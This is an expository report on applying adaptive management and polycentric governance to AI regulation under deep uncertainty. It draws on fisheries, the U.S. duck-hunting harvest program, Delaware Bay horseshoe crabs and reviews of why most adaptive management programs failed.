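# Adaptive and Polycentric Institutions for Governing AI under Deep Uncertainty

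## Why AI rules are made under deep uncertainty

Adaptive management and polycentric governance are two approaches to governing systems that nobody can predict well. Ecologists developed adaptive management in the 1970s for fisheries and other natural resources. Political economists developed the idea of polycentric governance from 1961 onward, in studies of how American cities supply water and policing. In the past few years, legal scholars and policy researchers have proposed both for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The proposals rest on the claim that governments have to write rules for AI before anyone can say with confidence what the technology will do or what the rules will achieve.

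### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. People can calculate risk as the probability of an event times the loss if it happens. An insurer can do this for house fires if it has long records of them. Under uncertainty, nobody can reliably estimate the odds.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) sorts planning problems into four levels by how much planners know about the future. At the first, the past is a good enough guide, as with mail delivery. At the second, planners can attach probabilities to what may happen, as a shopper roughly does when choosing a supermarket line. Ordinary uncertainty begins at the third level, where planners can describe a few plausible futures but have no probabilities for them. The sensible choice there is a fixed policy that works acceptably in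 most of those futures, such as keeping an umbrella in the trunk of the car. At the fourth level, deep uncertainty, there are too many plausible futures to pin down, or planners know only that they do not know.

The usual definition of deep uncertainty comes from a 2003 book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Disagreement alone can therefore create deep uncertainty. If two groups of competent experts hold firm but conflicting models of what AI will do, the legislator who must choose between them is deeply uncertain even though neither group is.

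The distinction matters because a fixed policy depends on planners having anticipated the relevant futures. Most forecasters for the Channel Tunnel, the rail link between England and France, left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. Marchau and colleagues want planners in such situations to replace "predict-then-act" with "monitor and adapt", which means watching events and changing the policy as knowledge grows. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that experts who keep offering predictions under these conditions often lose the public's trust. Monitoring and adapting also has drawbacks, but Marchau and colleagues expect it to be worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and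 policymakers have many options.

### What people dispute about AI

One source of uncertainty is the pace of AI progress. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four capability measures and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem in steps before answering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes progress as accelerating, and sketches a future stage in which its model Claude builds and trains its own successors. How close that stage is depends on how much AI already speeds up AI researchers. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, cites two self-reported estimates of this speedup, one of about fourfold and one of about twofold, and warns that a controlled experiment to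 measure it is very hard to run.

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly improve their successors, could take far longer to change daily life, because companies must redesign their work and governments must build expertise. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has drawn up scenarios to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster growth, and that it thinks the evidence cannot rule any of them out. Epoch AI's result counts against the plateau, but a curve fitted to past scores does not settle what will happen over the next four years. Still, if pace were the only unknown, AI might be a third-level problem, because a government could look for a policy that works in each of the OECD's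 handful of scenarios.

The harms are harder to list. Xavier cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The group found that scams, fraud, blackmail, non-consensual imagery and some cyber misuse are already happening, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. There is no record of the largest possible harms, and people disagree even on how to weigh them. Some scholars argue that a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock (2026) reply in *Radical Optionality* that the benefits may be just as unbounded, since powerful AI in the right hands could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. Better statistics on fraud will not resolve that disagreement, because it is about models of the world and the value of outcomes, as in the definition of deep uncertainty.

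The effects of the rules themselves are also uncertain. The same expert group reports limited evidence on how well developers' own safety frameworks work in practice. People turn to history instead and draw opposite lessons from it. Winter and Bullock recall the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, places the demand for AI legislation in a cycle as old as the printing press: "We marvel, then we fear, then we regulate." By contrast, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, credits the industrial democracies with remarkable success over forty years in cutting pollution and containing the dangers of new technologies. Regulation has both failed and succeeded, and which record applies to AI depends on what kind of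 technology it is and when in its development governments act.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Law changes more slowly than technology, a gap scholars call the pacing problem. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, attribute it to lawmakers' habit of leaving statutes unchanged for five or ten years, or permanently. Lawmakers have a good reason for doing this, because people need stable rules to plan their affairs and defend their rights.

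Reuel and Undheim's main example is the European Union's AI Act. ChatGPT appeared after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and before its approval in March 2024. The draft sorted AI systems into tiers according to the risk of their use, but foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products, have no single use. Negotiators had to add provisions for them midway. They argue that the Act might have been largely useless against these models if the models had taken off after it was enacted.

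The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Article 51 empowers the Commission to amend this threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that avoids the full legislative procedure. This weakens Reuel and Undheim's objection that better algorithms could make the number meaningless and that the text has no provision for revisiting it. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* makes the stronger criticism that the Commission reviews the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses only once a year and the governance provisions only every four years, and then decides for itself whether to propose a change.

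A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem, but it would still face the difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012), and that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. A technology is easy to change early on, but its effects show only once people use it at scale, so even a parliament that could legislate overnight would not know what to enact. Once the effects are visible, companies and customers depend on the technology and will defend it.

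Administrative law can make this worse. *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, a law article on products such as e-cigarettes and self-driving cars, argues that American agencies wait because they need a good deal of evidence before they may issue a rule. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains the political strength to block the agencies. Winter and Bullock see the same danger in waiting to govern AI, because governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so a state that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late.

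Collingridge's dilemma is only a tendency, and governments have often escaped it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* classifies cases by how much people knew and, separately, by how much they could control. Some technologies were new but did harm through familiar chemistry, so regulators could foresee the damage. With nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers could not calculate every path to disaster, but a limited number of competent organizations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection. The worst cases include what the article calls weakly defined technologies, and it counts artificial intelligence among them. The name of such a technology covers a changing set of capabilities, so a rule written for that name covers too much or too little.

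Training the largest AI models costs so much that, as Reuel and Undheim observe, even universities cannot do it. This leaves regulators a small number of developers to supervise, which makes training look more like aviation. Customers then use the models in every trade, and that use is probably much harder to supervise. An argument for or against a particular kind of AI rule can therefore be right about training and wrong about use.

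### Two traditions of governing without prediction

Fisheries managers faced a similar tension. Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters argued that people overfish even where laws forbid it, because nobody knows exactly how large a catch is safe and political pressure favors a larger one when there is doubt. Hilborn and Walters had already helped found adaptive management, the best-known response to this problem.

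One response to Collingridge's dilemma is adaptive management, a term that the ecologist C. S. Holling, along with Walters and Hilborn, introduced to natural resource management in the late 1970s. Managers should use each decision to test rival ideas of how the system works, and use the results in the next decision. This lets them act before they have the knowledge they need, and gain it by acting. Managers of North American waterfowl have applied the approach to sport hunting. But Williams and Brown (2013), who favor it, concede in *Adaptive Management* that after forty years there were relatively few success stories. Any case for applying it to AI has to account for that record.

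Polycentric governance, in which several partly independent authorities govern at once and take account of one another, has a different origin. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren asked whether the patchwork of public and private agencies serving American metropolitan areas was as chaotic as reformers said when they called for one government in each area. *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture (2009), recounts the studies that followed, first of water supply in California and then of policing in 80 metropolitan areas. Police departments seldom duplicated one another's work, and areas with many departments were no less efficient than areas with few. The exceptions were radio communication and crime laboratories, which worked best with a small number of providers. In principle, many authorities can try different approaches, and citizens can compare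 the results. But these studies dealt with local services, and a badly run police department mostly harms its own town. The findings may not carry over to AI, because a dangerous model can spread beyond the jurisdiction of a lax regulator.

### What the proposals for AI ask for

Reuel and Undheim made one of the more detailed early proposals, borrowing explicitly from environmental governance. They want government committees of permanent officials and invited outside experts to review the technology regularly. The first AI law would either allow a shorter procedure for changes these committees recommend or schedule rounds of revision in advance. They also ask for mandatory registers of AI incidents and suggest directing perhaps three percent of AI investment to governance and safety. They acknowledge that their design risks limited oversight, shallow analysis, uncertainty for business, and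 industry capture of the regulator. Their remedies include third-party review boards and published timetables for rule changes, but the timetables would sacrifice some of the speed the design was meant to provide.

The 2026 proposals differ mainly on what governments should do first. Xavier, writing for ministries, courts and other public bodies, calls for rules that tighten automatically when defined capabilities or incidents appear, and for a review every three or six months. Winter and Bullock would delay most substantive regulation and spend almost without limit on the state's ability to regulate later. Others start from polycentric ideas. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes common rules against catastrophic concentrations of power while letting countries experiment on the rest, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) builds on Elinor Ostrom's principles for resources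 that communities manage themselves.

The most careful statement of where adaptive rules fit is by the risk scholar Jonathan Wiener. Wiener (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, published in September, names four features that emerging technologies often share:

- Information is scarce at the start.
- The technology keeps changing, in successive versions.
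- Extreme outcomes are possible, good or bad.
- People may react to the regulation itself, by evading it or by turning against it.

Wiener recommends adaptive regulation, with periodic review and updating, as the default, and ties this recommendation to the first two features. For extreme outcomes, Wiener advises specifying them in advance and planning through scenarios, and for reactions, preparing to cope with the harm as well as to prevent it. This division is sensible because regulators can learn from many small failures and correct the rule, but they cannot count on learning from a catastrophe in time to do so.

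There is little evidence that adaptive and polycentric institutions work for governing AI, or for which uses and under what conditions they might. Xavier says he has not tested his framework, and Reuel and Undheim suggest that governments begin with a few pilots. These institutions have a longer record in managing fisheries, rivers and city services, but those differ from AI in ways that may matter a great deal.

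## Adaptive management: learning by managing

A fisheries agency has to set a catch limit every season, even when its biologists disagree about how the fish will respond. Adaptive management uses each season's limit to test their competing theories. Holling set out the approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Walters and Hilborn studied the trade-off between learning quickly and meeting this year's target.

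According to *Avoiding the pitfalls of adaptive management implementation in Swedish silviculture*, adaptive management originally meant that managers compared their options through planned field experiments and worked with the people affected, both to reduce conflict and to draw on their knowledge. Later writers have used the term much more loosely, some for little more than good practice with some follow-up. Williams and Brown's framework stays fairly close to the original concept.

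### The two loops

The method runs in this order:

1. Managers and the people with a stake in the decision agree on objectives, such as the largest catch the stock can sustain.
2. They list the actions they are prepared to take.
3. They write rival models, each built on a different hypothesis about how the system works, and give each a starting weight that reflects their confidence in it.
4. They decide what to measure, and how, so that the data will bear on the decision.
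5. They work out what each model predicts for each action.
6. They take the action that best serves the objectives, given the current state of the system and the current weights.
7. They measure what happened.
8. They raise the weight of the models that predicted well, lower the others, and go back to step 5 for the next decision.

The planning in steps 1 to 4 is slow, and Williams and Brown say that projects often run into trouble there because important parties were left out or never agreed on the problem. If managers can act on only one thing at a time, everyone has to accept the same action. Projects with many similar lakes or forest plots need less agreement, because managers can try one group's proposal in some and another group's in others, and compare the results.

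Steps 5 to 8 form the fast loop, in which managers learn about the fish or the river. Every few years they should interrupt it and reopen the planning steps, including the objectives. Williams and Brown call the combination double-loop learning, a term from the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. This slow loop is needed because people's values shift and because the data sometimes reveal patterns that nobody had modeled. Williams and Brown (2018) argue that learning about these elements of the decision is at least as important as learning about the resource. The risk is that a group that dislikes the fast loop's recommendations can use the slow loop to change the objective.

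### How evidence changes the weights

Suppose an agency has two models of a fish stock and gives each a weight of 0.50. In model A, ocean conditions limit the stock, so fishing less will help only slightly. In model B, fishing keeps the stock down. If the agency halves the catch, model A predicts an abundance index of 105 next year and model B predicts 130. The survey that measures the index has a standard deviation of 10.

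The agency halves the catch, and the survey gives 120. That is 1.5 standard deviations above A's prediction and 1 below B's. With normally distributed errors, the likelihood of a result is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the prediction in standard deviations. This works out at 0.325 for A and 0.607 for B, so the result was about 1.9 times as likely under B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies each weight by its likelihood and rescales the weights to add up to one:

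B's new weight = (0.50 × 0.607) / (0.50 × 0.607 + 0.50 × 0.325) ≈ 0.65

A second year with the same predictions and the same result would raise B to about 0.78. If the survey had been less precise, with a standard deviation of 20, the first reading of 120 would have raised B only to 0.54.

If the agency had left the catch alone, both models would have predicted an index of 100. Any survey result would have fit them equally well, and B's weight would have stayed at 0.50 after one year or twenty. Better monitoring would not have helped, because the agency would have taken no action for which the models' predictions differed.

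The weights are also only relative. If the survey had returned 160, B's weight would have risen above 0.999, even though 160 is three standard deviations from B's prediction. A sensible biologist would conclude that both models are missing something, but the formula cannot show this because it only divides confidence among the models included.

### What adaptive management is not

The fish example helps distinguish adaptive management from similar methods, such as trial and error, in which managers keep a policy until it fails and then try another. *Strategic Adaptive Management for Transparency, Accountability and Learning* distinguishes the two by adaptive management's formal process for learning, which trial and error lacks. Without a recorded prediction, managers can see that a policy failed but learn little about why. *BREMi*, a paper on evaluating nature reserves, adopts a definition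 from Bormann and colleagues that makes the same point, describing adaptive management as "not simply changing management direction in the face of failed policies".

The more common mistake is to treat monitoring alone as adaptive management. Williams and Brown report that many managers believe they already practice adaptive management because they collect data. Someone who surveys the fish every year without rival predictions to test learns how many fish there are, but not which theory of the stock to trust.

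Wait-and-see managers delay intervening and hope that natural variation will reveal how the system works. This avoids the harm a bad intervention could do but, much like keeping the catch unchanged, it produces little evidence about how the system responds to management.

Steady-state managers pick what they believe is the ideal condition and try to correct every departure from it. Williams and Brown object that natural systems have no such equilibrium. They add that the practice makes it hard to identify what caused a change. For example, if an agency cuts the catch whenever warm water shrinks a fish stock, it cannot tell whether a later recovery came from the cut or from cooler water. Over time, steady-state management also leaves the system more vulnerable to shocks.

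The approach most similar to adaptive management is what Williams and Brown call conventional state-specific management. Managers set explicit objectives, use a model and collect new data every year. However, they use only one model and assume it is right, so the data can change their estimate of how many fish there are but not their view of how fishing affects the population.

### Active and passive forms

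In active adaptive management, managers choose actions partly to learn from the results. In the passive form, they follow their current best model and update it with whatever data arrive. The passive form lacks controls and replication, so it is weaker at separating cause from coincidence. The active form costs more to plan and monitor. *A niche for null models in adaptive resource management* points out that it may also require managers to push a system away from its best condition for a while, for instance by changing a population's size to see how its growth responds.

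*Four conservation challenges and a synthesis* distinguishes passive from active management by how managers value the future. Passive managers calculate future returns as if today's weights were permanent, while active managers account for how the weights will change depending on what they do now.

An invented example shows why this can reverse a decision. Suppose that halving the catch for a trial year costs the fishing fleet $3 million. Keeping the lower catch afterward gains $1 million a year for ten years if model B is right, and loses $2 million a year if model A is right. At equal weights, passive managers expect a lower catch to lose an average of $0.5 million a year on top of the first-year cost, so they leave the catch alone and learn nothing. Active managers take into account that they can return to the old catch after the trial. If the trial year settled the question, they would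 have an even chance of gaining $10 million for a $3 million outlay, which is worth $2 million on average. Because the survey in the example is imperfect, they would sometimes draw the wrong conclusion, which reduces the expected gain to about $0.5 million. With the sloppier survey, or with five years to benefit instead of ten, the trial would no longer pay and the passive choice would be correct.

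### Duck hunting in the United States

The strongest success of adaptive management is the yearly setting of American duck-hunting rules. Ducks migrate along four main routes, called flyways. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service sets limits on season dates and daily bags for each flyway, and the states choose their seasons within those limits. In 1992, a working group of American and Canadian officials and flyway representatives began to review the science behind the rules. The Service adopted the group's proposal for adaptive harvest management in 1995.

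*Adaptive Harvest Management* (2021), the Service's report for the 2022 season, describes how the program worked with its main species, the mallard. The objective was the largest total harvest over the long term, which requires a population that lasts. The main actions were three packages of rules: restrictive, moderate and liberal. There were four models, because biologists disagreed on two questions and each had two possible answers:

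- Hunting deaths might add to natural deaths (the additive hypothesis), or ducks might make up for them by dying less often from other causes (the compensatory hypothesis).
- Breeding success might fall steeply as the population grows (strong density dependence) or only slightly (weak density dependence).

Every year crews survey breeding ducks from the air and on the ground. Biologists band ducks and use the bands that hunters recover to estimate the share that hunters kill, and the Service surveys hunters about their take. The models also use the number of ponds on the Canadian prairie in May, because water there largely determines how many young the ducks raise. An optimization program then calculates the best package of hunting rules for every combination of duck numbers, habitat and model weights. The Service adopts the package for the current combination and compares the next duck count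 with the four models' predictions.

Each model began with a weight of 25 percent. The weights barely moved until 1999, when all four models underpredicted the change in the population, perhaps because they all lacked an important factor. Scientists then revised the models. *AHM for Mid-continent Mallards, 2002 Revisions* (2002) reports much less evidence for additive deaths and strong density dependence than the old versions had given. So the weights depended on how scientists built the models as well as on how the mallard population changed.

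In its 2003 report, after the revision, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave the two weak-density-dependence models a combined weight of 91 percent and the two additive models 58 percent. The figures were 88 and 62 percent in its report for the 2009 season, and over 99 and 72 percent by 2019. Johnson (2011), in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, found that the shift in weights up to 2007 had already made harvest policy more conservative than in the program's first years. One would expect this, because hunters have to take fewer birds if each bird shot is an extra death and a thinned population does not breed much faster.

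By these numbers, 24 years of data settled the breeding question but left the hunting question fairly open. The odds on additive deaths went from even to about 2.6 to 1, and two surveys like the one in the fish example would have moved them further. The unchanged catch suggests a reason. Surveys can separate the two hypotheses about hunting only if hunting pressure varies a good deal, and the Service chooses rules for their expected harvest, regardless of how much variation they create, which makes the program passive. Johnson (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, compared it with an active version and expected the passive one to perform nearly as well, given the available models, objectives and rules. Even the 99 percent needs some caution, since the Service itself warns that a model can predict well for reasons that have little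 to do with its biological assumptions.

Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, credit the program with reducing a long-standing quarrel over the rules, and say that each gain in knowledge led to better decisions. Several of them helped to build or run the program, so this is partly a self-assessment, and there is no comparable case without the program to test it against. But the claim about conflict is plausible, because the parties no longer had to agree on the biology before the season opened. They had already agreed on how the next count would change the weights.

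They found it harder to agree on what they wanted. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, called unresolved value judgments the greatest threat to the program, and two later changes support their view. In 2003 the state-run flyway councils asked the Service to rule out closed seasons whenever the mallard count was at least 5.5 million. When the Service took Alaskan birds out of the count in 2008, the obvious adjustment gave a threshold of 5.25 million, but simulations showed 70 percent more closures in two flyways, and the threshold became 4.75 million. The second change was to the program's objective, which in 2021 still discounted any harvest that would leave mid-continent mallards below a goal of 8.5 million. *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024), the report for the 2025 season, no longer includes this discount. Surveyors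 had counted 6.61 million of these mallards in 2024, and the report recommended liberal rules in all four flyways, where the old objective would have favored stricter ones. Liberal seasons at that population therefore depend partly on a judgment about how much a larger flock is worth, which can't be settled by survey data.

The program is still running in an altered form. The Covid-19 pandemic stopped most of the surveys in 2020 and 2021, so the weights could not be updated. A single model has since replaced the four mallard models. It estimates how far hunting deaths add to natural ones and how strong density dependence is, with a margin of error for each, so managers no longer have to choose between two extreme answers. The 2026 count went ahead, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) will be used to set the rules for the 2027–28 season.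 The hunting site Split Reed reports in *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) that the main survey area has 33.4 million breeding ducks in total, close to the year before, although mallards are at a 33-year low. The *Waterfowl Season Outlook* from Ducks Unlimited, a wetland conservation group, nevertheless predicts liberal rules again, and the scientists it cites blame the decline on drought and lost wetlands and see little effect from hunting.

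The legal process has changed too. Until this year, federal hunting rules expired at the end of each season, and the Service had to publish at least four documents to replace them. Between 2018 and 2025 it finished an average of only seven days before the season opened. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces the yearly rulemaking with a memorandum every three years. The Service still decides on harvest levels every year and must update the memorandum early if its decision frameworks call for a change. It announced in August, in *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026), that the first memorandum would run through the 2028–29 season. The fast loop remains on paper, but it depends more on the Service's own discipline because the rules now continue unless the Service acts.

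### Crabs and shorebirds in Delaware Bay

Adaptive management was also used in a smaller case, a dispute over the horseshoe crab harvest in Delaware Bay. Red knots, shorebirds that migrate to the Arctic, stop there every May to eat the crabs' eggs. In the 1990s, fishing crews caught more and more of the crabs for bait and medical research, and by the end of the decade red knots were in steep decline. Conservationists wanted the harvest stopped. Fishing groups replied that the birds had other food and that something else must be killing them. The data were noisy enough to support either side.

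The program turned each position into a model. In the first, scarce crabs sharply reduce both the birds' survival and their breeding. In the second, hungry birds survive but fail to breed. In the third, crabs have no effect on the birds. A committee of state and federal agencies, conservation groups and the fishing industry agreed on an objective that covered both the harvest and the birds. The options ranged from a full ban to a catch of several hundred thousand crabs, with separate limits for males and females. Each year managers set the harvest, estimate the numbers of crabs and birds, and update the models' weights by Bayes' rule, as in the fish example. Every few years the committee reconsiders the objectives and the models.

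Williams and Brown count this as a success, along with the management of duck hunting, of a dam on an Alabama river and of hikers near golden eagle nests in Alaska. They judge a program by whether it runs the whole cycle, produces knowledge and uses that knowledge in decisions, so it can succeed before anyone knows whether the birds have recovered.

### When to use it

Williams and Brown do not recommend the method for every problem. Their conditions come down to these:

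- The system changes over time and responds to what managers do. If drought governs duck numbers and hunting hardly matters, better knowledge of hunting is worth little.
- Managers are uncertain about the effects of their actions, and less uncertainty would lead to better decisions.
- They act repeatedly, or on one site after another, so that an early result can improve a later decision.
- Monitoring can detect the effects, and someone will pay for it for as long as the program lasts.
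- The results have a route back into the decision, through an organization that is willing to admit it does not know the answer.

Williams and Brown say that another approach may be more useful and less costly than adaptive management when managers already know what to do, cannot monitor the effects or cannot act on the findings. Even then, they advise keeping the affected people involved and the policy flexible enough to change.

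They also warn that last year's result is a poor guide if the system that produced it has since changed, with climate change as their main example. They suggest three ways to cope: build the outside driver of change into the models, confine learning to periods when the system is fairly stable, or write several scenarios of how the system may change and use the yearly data to judge which one is unfolding.

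## Why most adaptive management programs failed

Most attempts at adaptive management never got as far as the duck-hunting program. The best-known tallies come from Carl Walters, one of the method's founders. His 1997 paper, *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, reviewed 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had joined over twenty years. Seven led to fairly large management experiments, in which managers deliberately varied a policy to measure its effects, but only two of these had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners could not think of a practical experiment. The remaining 16 disappeared without a visible product or got stuck in endless model building.

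These were projects Walters happened to work on, including the restoration of the Florida Everglades, so they are not a random sample. *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (Walters, 2007) covered more than 100 cases, from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef, and reached much the same conclusion. Most had failed in the sense that no experimental program ever began, and the few that did begin had serious monitoring problems.

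Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, drew their sample from the published literature. In October 2011 they searched a database of journal articles for the term and then applied stricter and stricter filters:

| What remained at each stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation | 1,336 |
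| Articles that gave it a prominent place in the title, keywords or abstract | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects described in those 61 articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that also compared the results with an underlying model | 13 |

Westgate and colleagues stress that fewer than 5 percent of the articles (61 of 1,336) describe a project. That is a fair criticism of the literature, but the percentage is not a failure rate, because many of the other articles were theory or commentary. The 54 projects are a better base for a failure rate, and about a quarter of them passed the last filter. Another 58 articles described projects that were still being set up. Either many projects had started recently or most never get past planning, and Westgate and colleagues could not tell which.

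### Modeling in place of testing

Walters (1997) blames these failures on four things, starting with faith in models. In seven of his 25 cases, agencies followed the first planning model with years of data gathering and increasingly detailed simulation, apparently hoping that a precise enough model would make the experiment unnecessary. At one workshop, an agency representative called the planning models "toy models" that would eventually be replaced by "real models".

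Adding detail to a population model often does not improve its predictions, because the model multiplies estimates together and their errors can compound. To predict how many young fish each adult will produce, a modeler multiplies the number of eggs by the survival rates of eggs, fry and juveniles. If each of these four numbers is 20 percent too high, the prediction is about double the true value (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A more detailed model splits these rates into more factors, with less field data to support each one.

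Historical data often cannot settle the matter either. Lake trout in the Great Lakes crashed after fishing increased sharply and the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish, invaded at about the same time. A model in which the lamprey caused most of the crash and a model in which fishing caused most of it can both fit the record, but they give different predictions of what would happen if managers controlled only one of the two.

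Walters still sees a use for models. On the Kootenai River, he and Josh Korman used one to investigate why white sturgeon had stopped producing young after the Libby Dam was built. If the loss of backwater habitat had been the cause, the failure would have come many years earlier than it did. If the loss of nutrients had been the cause, it would have come several years later. The timing fitted the reduction in summer flows. Walters and Korman could rule out two explanations because they predicted different dates. The lake trout record did not allow explanations to be ruled out this way. The AI counterpart of this first cause of failure is to keep refining forecasts and pre-release evaluations of models without ever comparing outcomes under different rules.

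### The cost and risk of experiments

Some experiments are too risky to run. To learn whether fishing or the environment drives the swings in Pacific halibut numbers, managers would have to let heavy fishing continue while the stock declined. Walters accepts the objection in this case, but thinks most objections of this kind are excuses for delay, because the people who raise them compare the experiment with a safe alternative that doesn't exist.

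Walters's example is the Hudson River, where nuclear plants suck in fish larvae with their cooling water. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could cost as much as $1 billion. An experiment that synchronized the plants' refueling shutdowns, so that larval deaths rose and fell on a two-year cycle, would cost several million dollars a year. Walters argues that if there is even a 10 percent chance that a court or legislature will order the towers, refusing to experiment has a much higher expected cost of $100 million. The argument works only if the experiment would lower the chance of that order, and it might instead show that the larval deaths do harm fish populations. Still, the argument recognizes that keeping the status quo has an expected cost, which people often treat as zero.

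Timing makes the case harder because fish and wildlife populations often need a decade or two to respond fully, while the fleet or the power company pays at once. At a 3 percent discount rate, a benefit worth $10 million in twenty years is worth about $5.5 million today, and the people who bear the cost may never see it. Monitoring adds to the cost, although Walters reports cheaper ways to do it, such as paying fishing-lodge owners in British Columbia to record catches on more than a dozen experimental lakes. With AI, this objection would come from developers asked to withhold or restrict a model in some places so that regulators have a comparison.

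The obvious way to reduce an experiment's cost is to run a small pilot, and in the 1970s this idea led to a dispute over sockeye salmon in the Fraser River in British Columbia. The fishery takes fish from many distinct stocks, which fishing had greatly reduced. Based on recent data, Walters and Ray Hilborn believed the stocks would rebuild to much higher and more productive levels if the fleet caught less, and they recommended an experiment to find out. Biologists at Canada's Department of Fisheries and Oceans instead proposed changing the number of spawning fish at just one or a few sites, which would barely affect the commercial fishery.

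Walters and Hilborn replied that the pilot would be misleading. Many of the river's historical spawning grounds were empty, and they thought salmon might recolonize them only when the occupied grounds became crowded, which could take a large increase in spawners across the whole river. If the biologists had doubled the spawners on one gravel bed that was already nearly full, the extra fish would have competed for space and left few additional young, and the result would have seemed to show that catching fewer fish does no good. Any fish that moved to an empty stream would have been too few to start a new population, and probably nobody would have been counting there.

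They cited pink salmon in the same river as evidence that recolonization could matter. Early in the twentieth century, a landslide blocked the pink salmon's route and almost eliminated them from the upper basin. In the early 1950s a few thousand spawners appeared in one upriver tributary, and by the late 1980s several million were returning. This shows that a small dispersal can have large effects, but not that crowding causes dispersal, and pink salmon are thought to stray from their home streams more than sockeye do. The comparison therefore does not prove that the large experiment would have been worthwhile. The objection to the pilot is stronger because it holds whichever theory about the sockeye was right. Both theories predicted a disappointing result at a single site, so the pilot could not have distinguished between them.

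### Self-interest in agencies and research groups

Walters's main example of a wasted opportunity is the Columbia River, where agencies had been planning for adaptive management for over a decade when he wrote. Dam operators released more water in spring to help young salmon reach the sea faster, at a cost of more than $40 million a year in lost power. The benefit was extremely uncertain. Salmon survival at sea, hatchery practices and habitat were also changing, so nobody could isolate the effect of the extra water. Walters proposed varying the spring flow from year to year, for instance by alternating high and normal flows within two-year blocks. This would have made the effect measurable and reduced the loss of power.

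According to Walters, people refused such bargains because of their own interests. Agency staff told him they had to present policies with confidence, because politicians would take doubt for weakness. Scientists had their own projects to fund, and could always argue that managers needed to understand one more process before acting. Delay was often rational for senior officials, because a bold experiment brings immediate protests and possible embarrassment, whereas a problem left alone may fix itself or become a successor's responsibility.

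Johnson and Pine go further in *Governing for Learning*, arguing that the failures were structurally predictable because agencies that reward compliance over candor will, over years of promotions, end up with leaders who are poorly suited to admitting mistakes. Their remedies include creating a dedicated post for a neutral decision analyst, recording each cycle's predictions and results in writing, and crediting managers in performance reviews for changing course. They base these remedies on experience and have not tested them. Johnson helped run the waterfowl program, which probably makes his view better informed but may lead him to overrate what worked there.

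Walters also observes that the experiments that went ahead mostly had a single lead agency and a few dedicated people. Planning broke down on the Columbia, the Upper Mississippi and the Everglades, where several agencies with overlapping mandates had to cooperate. This suggests that adaptive management may be hard to combine with polycentric governance. In AI policy, the people with similar interests to protect are regulators who have promised that a rule will work, researchers who want funding for their own evaluations, and companies that would rather not be compared.

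### Conflicts over values

Walters found that the worst quarrels over rivers were among people who all wanted to protect nature, while power producers and other water users were often fairly flexible. Decades of water control in the Everglades, for example, had created habitats that some rare species came to depend on. The snail kite, a bird of prey, was abundant in an area where managers kept the water pooled, and the Cape Sable sparrow had moved into places where natural floods used to prevent suitable plants from growing. Restoring the old flooding would help the wading birds, whose numbers had fallen substantially, but might hurt both species.

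Administrators like to compromise in such cases, but Walters warns that an ecological compromise can give everyone the worst result. A modest spring flood below the Libby Dam, for example, might ruin trout spawning and still be too small to help the sturgeon. Research does not remove the problem. According to Westgate and colleagues, researchers had published more than 2,200 articles on the Everglades by 2012, but incorporating them into a management plan had taken a huge amount of time and effort.

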